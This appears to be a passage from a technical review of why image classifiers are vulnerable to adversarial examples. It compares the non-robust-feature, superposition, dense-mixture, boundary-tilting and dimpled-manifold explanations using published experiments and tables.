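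Making a classifier more robust doesn't always make it less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces one that is accurate and fragile.

### What the relabelled images teach

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on this work, with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two initially sceptical commenters independently reproduced the relabelling result. The disagreement was mostly about how to interpret that result.

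One worry was that the attack might add robust features to the images. When the targets are random, the visible content is unrelated to the new labels, so even a tiny change towards the target class creates a correlation that a network can learn. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. After training on the random-target set, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean test images, so robust features may account for part of the network's 63.3%. After training on the next-class set, it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so the network's 43.7% on that set still needs another explanation.

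*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabeled. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that this experiment and the earlier one with altered images are both forms of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

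In Wallace's experiment, however, the information is in the labels. If a network labels a horse on grass as a frog, that label shows that the network associates green with frogs. In the next-class set, each label depends only on the true class, so the labels contain no information about the first network, and the information must come from the perturbations. The new network may well be copying the first one's features, but those features must be useful, because the new network can use them to classify new photographs.

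The formal definition held up less well than the experiments. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The definition counts the mixture as useful and non-robust, even though its useful part is robust. The relabelling result doesn't come from such mixtures, because the attack would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would then associate the useful part with the wrong class. But the definition doesn't distinguish these mixtures from features whose useful part is fragile. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and called the definition vacuous. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on all natural images, so every dataset has non-robust features.

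### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran also built adversarial examples that don't teach a new network anything about the target class. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may make the picture a little bluer, because planes often appear against the sky. To avoid adding such evidence, Nakkiran attacked one network, f, with the help of ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each step of the attack reduces

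loss(f, target class) + average loss(fᵢ, true class),

so the altered image has to fool f while the other ten still recognise it. The table compares this with an ordinary attack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Its last two rows describe a network trained on altered images with the next class as the label.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
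| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network's correct answers on clean images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network's shifted answers on clean images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Almost every image therefore has an adversarial example nearby that depends on a peculiarity of one network. These perturbations may still contain some useful features, however. The second term of the loss favours any change that raises the ten networks' confidence in the true class, so the attack may add fragile features of that class. In the relabelled set, those features would also support the shifted label.

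Nakkiran gave a second example, in which the data have no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A network that had learned 10,000 training images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, changed its answer for nearly every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network had been robust after one pass through the training data, and became fragile because it memorised the wrong labels.

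The original researchers, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), accepted these results in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They said they had never meant to claim that features explain all adversarial examples, only that removing the bugs from a network will not make it robust as long as it also relies on fragile features. They added that Nakkiran's examples rarely fool other networks, which is what one would expect if ordinary adversarial examples fool other networks because the networks share features.

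### How often attacks use features

In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues proposed a measure for estimating how common each kind is, if both exist. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights. They compared the four networks' average outputs for the original and altered images, and divided the difference by its typical size for two clean images from the classes concerned. A value near 1 means that the attack changed features that all these networks use, while a value near 0 means that it exploited a quirk of the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

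The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a value below 0.1. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

| L-infinity budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not given |
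| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 32/255 | not given | not given | 3.5% |

Very small perturbations mostly exploit bugs, and larger ones mostly change features. Sharpness-aware minimisation made bugs rarer but did not make features harder to change. With either this method or standard training, an L-infinity change of about 0.013 was enough on average to change the features, whereas adversarial training raised the required change to 0.051.

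Nakkiran found a bug for 98.6% of images at 8/255, so the 0.2% in the standard column doesn't mean that bugs are rare at that budget. An ordinary attack follows the gradient, which usually leads to features when the budget is larger. The measure also identifies features only by whether several networks respond to them. Networks with the same architecture and training data could share a quirk that predicts nothing, and the measure would count it as a feature.

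### Useful to which learning method?

Li and colleagues doubted that non-robust features should be called useful. A meaningless mark stamped on every picture of one class would also help a network classify, but it wouldn't capture what the class is. They reasoned that truly useful features should help more than one kind of learning, so they trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 in four ways. One was ordinary supervised training with labels. The other three learn from images alone. Contrastive learning matches different versions of the same image, masked image modelling fills in missing patches, and a diffusion model removes noise. They then trained a linear classifier on top of each network and compared its accuracy with what the same method achieves on natural images.

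All four methods kept at least 79.1% of their normal accuracy with robust features. With non-robust features, supervised training still worked well, but the worst method kept only 30.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues more than it refutes it. Under their definition, a feature only has to correlate with the label, and on the non-robust set it evidently does. A method that fills in missing patches trains without labels, so its training does little to preserve a faint signal when the visible content explains nearly all of the pixels. In the non-robust set, the visible content comes from an unrelated starting image, so a classifier that depends on it is bound to do badly.

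### Accuracy and vulnerability along the same directions

If a network's accuracy depends on fragile features, the directions that matter for classification should also be the ones an attacker uses. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found this in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, a year before Ilyas and colleagues published their work. They computed short adversarial perturbations for many images and extracted a set of perpendicular directions, starting with those most prominent in the perturbations. Then they kept only each image's components along some of these directions.

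The networks could often classify about as well as before using only a relatively small number of the most prominent directions, and the least prominent ones contributed little. Accuracy along the prominent directions was almost the same on training and test images, so overfitting doesn't explain the vulnerability along them. When Jetley and colleagues confined an attack to some of the directions, it needed only a small perturbation if those directions were also useful for classification, and a much larger one if they weren't. Viewed as image patterns, the directions mean little to people. Adding or subtracting one that looks like stray scratches changed a CIFAR-10 network's classification from "bird" to "frog".

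A defence that discards vulnerable directions will therefore also reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this by shrinking images from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging them again before AlexNet classified them. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 55.80%, and existing perturbations changed the answer for only 32.75% of images instead of all of them. But perturbations ten times as long, still only about 2% of the image's length, changed the answer for 97.65%.

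Some of this coupling is unavoidable. A linear classifier, however robust, uses only the direction of its weight vector, and its shortest adversarial perturbation lies along that same direction. The more informative finding is that deep networks rely on a limited set of directions, largely the same for different images, and that such small perturbations along them can change the classification.

### What features imply about the size of the regions

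An attack that reverses a feature leads into a broad region. A classifier that uses only the faint pattern from the cat-and-truck example has a flat boundary, so the region beyond it is as broad as a region can be, and changing each pixel value by 0.01 is enough to bring a typical cat image to that boundary. A real network combines many features and has a curved boundary, but the results of Jetley and colleagues suggest something similar. The networks they studied respond strongly to changes in a limited number of directions and hardly at all to changes in most others, so an attacker who has crossed the boundary can move a long way in those other directions without returning to the correct class.

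The feature argument also explains why such a region should lie close to almost every image of a class, since the same faint signal helps to classify all of them. It does not predict what fraction of pixel space the region occupies.

Adversarial bugs may be closer to the small pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined. Crawford and colleagues applied slight random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the true class. Maps of the loss around a few examples showed a narrow dip at a bug and a much gentler slope where the attack had changed features. Neither test measures the width of a region, because a crop is a large move in pixel space and each map covers only two random directions. Still,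 the results suggest that a photograph can have a broad adversarial region and much smaller ones nearby.

Nobody knows how many fragile features a network uses, or in how many independent directions an attacker can reverse them. It is also unclear why networks learn fragile features even when robust ones would be enough, as they were for the networks trained on filtered images. Superposition, the overlap of features inside a network and the subject of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), may be another explanation for the results of the relabelling experiment.

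## The argument from features that share dimensions inside the network

One proposed explanation for why some features are fragile is superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has units. A layer with 512 units outputs 512 numbers, which form a point in a 512-dimensional space. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in that space, and the farther the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. At most 512 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so if the layer represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. An attacker can then change how strongly one feature registers by changing others that overlap with it.

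Overlap alone could mean that the layer has lost information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires that some decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Even a single dimension can hold two features in this sense if, for example, the network stores one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. One ReLU can then read the first feature, and another ReLU with the sign flipped can read the second. This method fails only when both features are present, so it becomes almost perfect as the features become rarer. A linear decoder, by contrast, always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

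### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. When there were five features, two dimensions, and each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the network arranged the five directions as a pentagon. If all five have length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. Let a₁ to a₅ be the strengths of the features in some input. The reading of the first feature is then

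a₁ + 0.31a₂ − 0.81a₃ − 0.81a₄ + 0.31a₅.

If only the second feature is present, at full strength, the first gets a false reading of 0.31. The network can remove this error by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to 0, although this also weakens the true readings. The correction fails if the second and fifth features are both present at full strength, but if features occur independently, each in 10% of inputs, both are present in only 1%.

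An attacker can choose combinations of features that rarely occur naturally. For example, raising the second and fifth features by 0.1 and lowering the third and fourth by 0.1 raises the reading for the first feature by 0.22, even though that feature has not changed.

With more features, each change can be smaller. Among 100 directions in 20 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by about 0.2 or more, so suppose that every pair overlaps by 0.2, half of them positively and half negatively. If each feature is present in 2% of inputs, with a strength anywhere between 0 and 1, a typical false reading is about 0.16. But an attacker who changes each of the other 99 features by 0.05, in whichever direction raises the reading, produces a false reading of 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.99, which is almost as strong as the real feature at its maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument uses the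 same arithmetic, but here the weights are overlaps that exist only because the layer has more features than dimensions.

The attack looks less impressive in the L2 norm, because its 99 small changes have a combined length of 0.50, while a typical input in this example has a length of about 0.8. If n directions are spread as evenly as possible over m dimensions, a perturbation of length ε can shift a reading by at most ε√(n/m), compared with ε when the directions don't overlap. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, superposition therefore makes the attack 2.2 times as effective. Superposition in a single layer would not explain the extreme fragility of image classifiers, though the errors could build up over many layers, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* argues.

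### More overlap, more vulnerability

Elhage and colleagues were the first to connect superposition with adversarial examples. They attacked their small networks with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not help, because when features are sparse, superposition is the best solution even with unlimited data. They were hesitant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability superposition explains.

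In August 2025 Gorton and Lewis took this further with networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, from every feature always being present to each feature having a 10% chance of being present. Networks trained on sparser data represented more features per dimension and were more vulnerable to a gradient attack. The one exception was an unexplained dip in vulnerability when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

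Changing the sparsity changes the inputs as well as the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make them underestimate the effect, since sparser inputs switch on fewer ReLUs that could pass on a perturbation. They also ran the experiment in reverse, keeping the sparsity fixed and training on equal parts clean and adversarial inputs. The adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension. In the pair they compared in detail, the average overlap in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. The robust networks also withstood attacks better than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too. Elhage and colleagues had already seen adversarial training reduce superposition in a brief trial, but they could eliminate it only with perturbations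 80% as long as the input.

Adversarial training may reduce overlap between features by discarding some of them. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones. This is not very surprising, because the attack could move an input a distance of about 1, while no weak feature was ever stronger than 0.2.

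### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task in which the true class is known after any perturbation. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the true class is the one whose inputs have the largest total. Their network compresses the inputs x into m numbers, h = Wₑx, and then computes a score w_c·h for each of k classes, where w_c is the network's direction for class c. If m is smaller than k, these directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

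Suppose an attacker wants class t to overtake class s. A perturbation δ changes the difference between their scores by

(w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ.

For a fixed L2 length, this is largest when δ points along Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s). In the trained networks, the inputs for each class c entered the narrow layer along a direction close to w_c, the direction the network used to read that class. The best attack therefore changes the inputs for class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s).

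Stevinson and colleagues use an example with three classes in two dimensions to show that the number of dimensions alone does not determine the attack. Class 1 is at (1, 0), class 2 is at (0, 1), and the attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. If class 3 lies halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), it overlaps equally with both, and the attack doesn't change its inputs. If class 3 is at (0.71, −0.71), the attack lowers its inputs by 1.41 for every 1 that it takes from class 1 and adds to class 2, so the unrelated class changes the most.

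Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched the direction predicted by the formula. Their cosine similarity to it was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with 0 for random directions. They would match even without superposition, because the formula is the gradient of the score difference, which is the same everywhere in a linear network, and projected gradient descent follows gradients. A more informative result is that an attack using only the network's outputs still reached a similarity of 0.55 with 90 classes.

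The best evidence comes from removing the bottleneck by giving the narrow layer as many dimensions as there were classes. The network then learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. Every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true class. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 for different degrees of crowding.

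| Size of the narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, which could explain part of the decline along each row, but not all of it, because a network with 10 classes in five dimensions scored 87.2%, while one with 8 classes in two dimensions scored 11.1%.

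Compression also makes the adversarial regions in this task broad. If 90 inputs pass through a layer with 30 dimensions, at least 60 independent directions of change have no effect on the layer or on any class score. Moving an adversarial example along any of these directions leaves the network's wrong answer unchanged, so the example remains adversarial as long as its true class stays the same.

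### When two networks share their overlaps

An attack depends only on the overlaps between feature directions. If a second network has the same directions, all rotated together, the overlaps are unchanged, so its best attacks are the same. Stevinson and colleagues therefore expected attacks to transfer between networks whose features are arranged similarly.

The researchers controlled how networks arranged their features by varying the correlations in the training data. Features that often occur together have more chances to interfere, so training tends to place them where they interfere least. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and the average transfer rate was 5%. When inputs were correlated in pairs, the arrangements were more alike and the rate was 33%. When all the classes formed a cycle in which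 neighbours often occurred together, the arrangements were almost the same and the rate was 98%. Each average covers 45 pairs of networks.

The 5% figure is striking because those networks had learned the same task from the same kind of data. On this account, transfer between image classifiers must come from correlations in photographs that lead different networks to arrange their features similarly. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them together, learned similar overlaps between classes when Stevinson and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The similarity disappeared when the researchers started from a network pretrained on millions of other pictures and fine-tuned it to nearly 100% accuracy. The account predicts poor transfer between such networks, at least for attacks that exploit overlaps between classes, but the researchers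 measured transfer only in the toy task.

Gorton and Lewis suggest, but did not test, that shared overlaps also explain why a network can learn to recognise cats from relabelled pictures of birds, as in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. The attack that makes a network classify a bird as a cat would activate a mixture of real features that overlap with those for cats, and a new network could learn from that mixture.

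### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Nobody has a list of the features that a network represents for photographs. Stevinson and colleagues therefore treated the classes as features, since the weights of the last layer give a direction for each class. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer and varied its width.

For each successful attack, they compared two lists of numbers. The first is each class's overlap with the attack direction, w_c·(w_t − w_s), computed from the weights alone. The second is how much the perturbation should raise each class's score, according to the gradients at the original image. They left out the original and target classes, which would match in any case. The table shows the correlation between the lists alongside accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the attacks had an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

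| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

At a width of 2, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. Part of this agreement arises because all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so moving the image from one class to another almost inevitably changes the other eight scores in a predictable pattern. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps predict little about the attack.

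The last column is a problem for the theory. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 removed most of the overlap between classes, but the network remained just as easy to fool. Over the same range, accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise rose from 50.2% to 77.2%. Stevinson and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that adversarial vulnerability isn't simply due to a lack of capacity. That seems right, but the results also suggest that overlap between classes in the last layer isn't the main cause. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, but this experiment didn't measure them.

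Features can also end up sharing dimensions in a network without a narrow layer. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tends to make a network use fewer of its available dimensions. As Stevinson and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But they used 0.1 in their other experiments, and the correlation was weak at that value.

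They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for a network to be vulnerable. An attack will exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, and in a network with enough dimensions to represent its features separately, that may be something other than superposition.

### Robust image networks and their features

Researchers cannot set the amount of superposition inside a full-size network and can only estimate it indirectly. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's output as a combination of a few directions from a large set. These directions serve as estimates of the features.

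Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, some of them adversarially trained against attacks of various sizes. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They interpret this as evidence that the more robust networks have less superposition, because an autoencoder has more to reconstruct when a layer holds more features, and say they can think of no other cause. Another possible cause is that robust networks produce less varied activations, which are easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

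They also counted how many directions were active for clean and altered images. Projected gradient descent raised the average in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. An attack that works by adding up many small interferences should activate many features at once, so the increase to 351 fits the theory. However, an autoencoder trained on natural images might use more directions to describe any unfamiliar activation, which could also explain the increase.

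Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. They used sparse autoencoders to calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, and then an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is 100 if 100 features have equal shares, and lower if a few of them dominate. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer.

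Adversarial training up to doubled the effective number of features on simple two-class tasks. It cut the number by up to 60% on ten-class tasks, although wide enough networks gained features even there. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest layers. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by pruning them if they don't. Gorton and Lewis's result could fit this pattern, because ImageNet is a much harder task for a network of the same design.

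This is strong evidence against the simple prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. It doesn't settle whether interference causes vulnerability, because F doesn't measure how much the features overlap. A robust network might represent more features with less interference between them. The absolute counts also depend on the settings of the autoencoder, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using them only for comparisons.

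### Mixed features without crowding

Training can mix features together even when each could have its own dimension. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved this in *Feature Purification* for a network with one hidden layer. Each input in their model has d dimensions and is the sum of a few features, chosen from d perpendicular directions M₁ to M_d, plus noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the feature strengths, with weights wⱼ*.

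After ordinary training, many of the hidden units have weights close to

Mⱼ + (k/d) × (the sum of wᵢ*Mᵢ over all the other features),

where k is roughly the number of features in an input, and constant factors are left out. The first term is a pure feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second a dense mixture, because it contains a little of every other feature.

Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that agrees with the label on average. Every feature contributes to the label, so a small amount of each builds up in the weights. This mixture has little effect on a natural input, which contains only a few features, but an attacker can add a tiny amount of every feature at once. For d = 10,000 and k = 28, an input of length 1 changes the mixture's contribution by about 0.003, while a perturbation of the same length along the mixture changes it by about 0.28, about 100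 times as much. The attack works for the same reason as in superposition, but here gradient descent creates the overlaps.

The mixtures barely affect the network's output on natural inputs, so ordinary training does little to remove them, even with unlimited data. They also don't depend on the random starting weights, so the same perturbation fools networks trained separately. In this model, adversarial training removes the mixtures and keeps the pure features while changing the weights only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar pattern in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to more than 42% while most units' weights stayed similar.

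The proof relies on simplifications. For example, the hidden units' thresholds rise on a fixed schedule instead of being trained. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves a related result in another setting, where gradient descent produces units that respond to an average of several useful features even though a robust network exists.

If crowding causes the vulnerability, a layer with room for every feature should remove it, as it did in the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, whereas widening the layer should not help if the cause is dense mixtures that gradient descent leaves in the weights. The vision transformers that stayed equally fragile at every width fit the second explanation better, but a fair test would also have to widen the earlier layers.

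## The argument from directions the training data leave unconstrained

Training may barely constrain how a network responds to changes in some directions of pixel space, because photographs vary much less in those directions than in others. A dense mixture of features survives training for a similar reason, since ordinary images hardly activate it. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated that 216 perpendicular directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, although each picture has 3,072 pixel values. How a network responds to changes in the other 2,856 directions makes little difference to its training loss. The decision boundary can therefore run very close to ordinary pictures in those directions without causing the network to misclassify them.

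*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) measures this gap by codimension, the dimension of the input space minus that of the data manifold. A sheet of paper in a room has codimension 1, while a manifold with 216 dimensions in the pixel space of CIFAR-10 has codimension 2,856. To withstand every perturbation of length up to ε, a classifier must be right everywhere within ε of the manifold, in a tube that has all 3,072 dimensions. A classifier can be right on the entire manifold and still be wrong in much of the tube, so this argument, unlike the one from concentration of measure, doesn't depend on any errors on natural images.

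Experiments on artificial data are consistent with this argument. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), networks that separated circles became steadily less robust as the codimension rose. In a similar test with planes, adversarial training also gave less protection at higher codimension.

### Tilting a flat boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed how a flat boundary can lie close to the data without losing accuracy. Suppose each picture is a point in a thin horizontal band, with cats on the left and trucks on the right. The horizontal positions have a standard deviation of 1, and the heights only 0.001. A vertical boundary through the middle separates the classes, and a truck at position 1 is a distance of 1 from it.

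Now rotate the boundary about its midpoint by an angle θ. Because the band is so thin, the boundary still cuts it at almost the same place, but the truck's distance from the boundary shrinks to cos θ. If the positions and heights follow bell curves, the share of pictures that change label is

(1/π) · arctan(0.001 · tan θ).

| Tilt | Distance from the truck to the boundary | Pictures that change label |
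|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.03% |
| 81° | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| 89° | 0.017 | 1.8% |

If the band had no thickness at all, no tilt below 90° would change any label.

At 81°, the shortest way across the boundary moves the truck 0.15 vertically and only 0.02 towards the cats. The moved point is about 150 standard deviations from the usual height, so it resembles no natural picture of either class. The region it enters is still half of the drawing, so a tilted boundary puts a very broad adversarial region close to every picture, without any small pockets.

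### Linear classifiers that are hard to fool

Tanay and Griffin proposed tilting as an alternative to the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the effect of a perturbation grows with the number of pixels. They object that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, the score of the original image, w·x, and the change caused by the perturbation, w·η, both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so their ratio stays constant.

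They tested this with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and added a little noise at both sizes. The error rate was 2.7% in both cases. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a perturbation of length 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

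The objection holds for enlarged digits, because the weights grow along with the strokes they match. But it does not apply when the signs of the weights are mostly unrelated to the picture, because the score then grows more slowly than the effect of an attack.

Tanay and Griffin also built a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and then a person can't tell the class either.

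They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the boundary tilted by only about 3° and the classifier remained hard to fool. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every noise image in the training set, the boundary tilted by about 87°, and barely visible perturbations could fool it. Both classifiers are linear and learned from the same kind of data, so linearity can't explain the difference.

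The same thing happened with the 3s and 7s, where the tilt grew from about 4° to 83° as Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty. At the weakest settings, the boundary tilted mostly along directions of low variance, and errors on new digits increased. They suggested that similar overfitting makes deep networks fragile.

But tilting the boundary can also improve accuracy. In the two-dimensional Gaussian example from Ilyas and colleagues' argument, the most accurate boundary is tilted by about 83° and classifies 98.7% of the data correctly, while an untilted one classifies 84.4%. Tanay and Griffin allow for this case, in which using an informative direction of low variance improves accuracy but makes the classifier fragile. The findings of Jetley and colleagues suggest that this is common in deep networks, since the directions their attacks used were also the ones that helped to classify new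 images.

A penalty on large weights does not always work either. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that every direction had the same variance, a common step called whitening, and chose the penalty that gave the best accuracy. The error rate fell to 1.5%, but perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could now change the label, because whitening had magnified directions that contained only rounding errors. The penalty works only if it applies to weights on the original pixels, but most layers of a deep network operate on features.

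### A boundary that lies flat against the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a version of this argument for curved boundaries. The data manifold can be pictured as a horizontal sheet halfway up a room, with cats and trucks in different places on it. Shamir and colleagues argue that the decision boundary is usually a second sheet lying almost flat against the first, rather than a vertical wall between the cats and the trucks. The second sheet dips slightly below the cats and rises slightly above the trucks, and the network labels everything above it "cat" and everything below it "truck".

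In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. The boundary between cats and trucks starts in a random position, and the "clinging" phase brings it close to the data everywhere. Where the boundary passes well above the data, the network classifies all the images there as trucks, so the misclassified cats pull the boundary down, while the trucks hardly affect it. Where it passes well below, the misclassified trucks pull it up. In the slower "dimpling" phase, the boundary bends gently around individual groups of images. If the network's scores change steeply in the directions perpendicular to the sheet on which the data lie, shallow dimples are enough to separate the classes, and short perturbations are enough to cross the boundary. Above and below the data are vast sets of images that look like neither cats nor trucks, and an adversarial perturbation only has to reach the near edge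 of one of them.

The model also gives a geometric account of why networks can learn from relabelled adversarial images. Suppose the boundary passes a distance ε below each cat and ε above each truck. An attack moves cats down by 2ε and trucks up by 2ε. A new network trained on these images with swapped labels must put its boundary above the lowered cats, now labelled "truck", and below the raised trucks, now labelled "cat". If it leaves a gap of ε from each image, its boundary is where the old one was, so it classifies unaltered pictures correctly.

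Shamir and colleagues saw both phases in small networks trained on points along a line in a plane, and on points in a plane in three-dimensional space. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. That fits their explanation, but the distance was already small before training, and we can't tell from its fall whether the boundary lies parallel to the data.

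### Whether attacks avoid the manifold

A more direct test compares changes along the manifold with changes that leave it. Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them. Small changes to these numbers alter the rebuilt picture, and those alterations give the local directions of the manifold. They measured how much of an ordinary adversarial perturbation lies along these directions, and how large an adversarial perturbation must be when restricted to them.

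The table compares their results with what one would expect for the same number of random directions. The last row assumes a linear score, in which case restricting an attack to k random directions out of n makes the necessary perturbation √(n/k) times as long.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold directions | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Share of the perturbation's squared length along the manifold | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
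| Same share for a random perturbation | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Length needed along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Length needed along random directions | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Adversarial perturbations are almost perpendicular to the manifold, and attacks that stay on it must be several times as long. But nearly any perturbation is almost perpendicular to a manifold with so few dimensions, as Shamir and colleagues acknowledge. Godfrey and colleagues found that the success of attacks confined to random subspaces also depends on the subspace's dimension. Only the CIFAR-10 network was less sensitive along the manifold than along random directions, and only modestly so. The MNIST network was clearly more sensitive along the manifold.

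These measurements support Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's explanation better than the dimpled manifold explanation. Attacks leave the manifold mainly because many more directions lead away from it than along it. If the decision boundary lay flat against the data, each direction away from the manifold should be much more effective for an attack than a direction along it, but the table shows no such pattern.

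The autoencoders are also crude. For CIFAR-10, the average distance between a picture and its reconstruction was 7.88, while an unrestricted adversarial perturbation was about 0.30 long. The reported mean squared error implies a distance nearer 0.55, which is still longer than the perturbation. The approximate manifold may therefore miss directions in which real pictures vary. The researchers also trained the autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on only two classes each.

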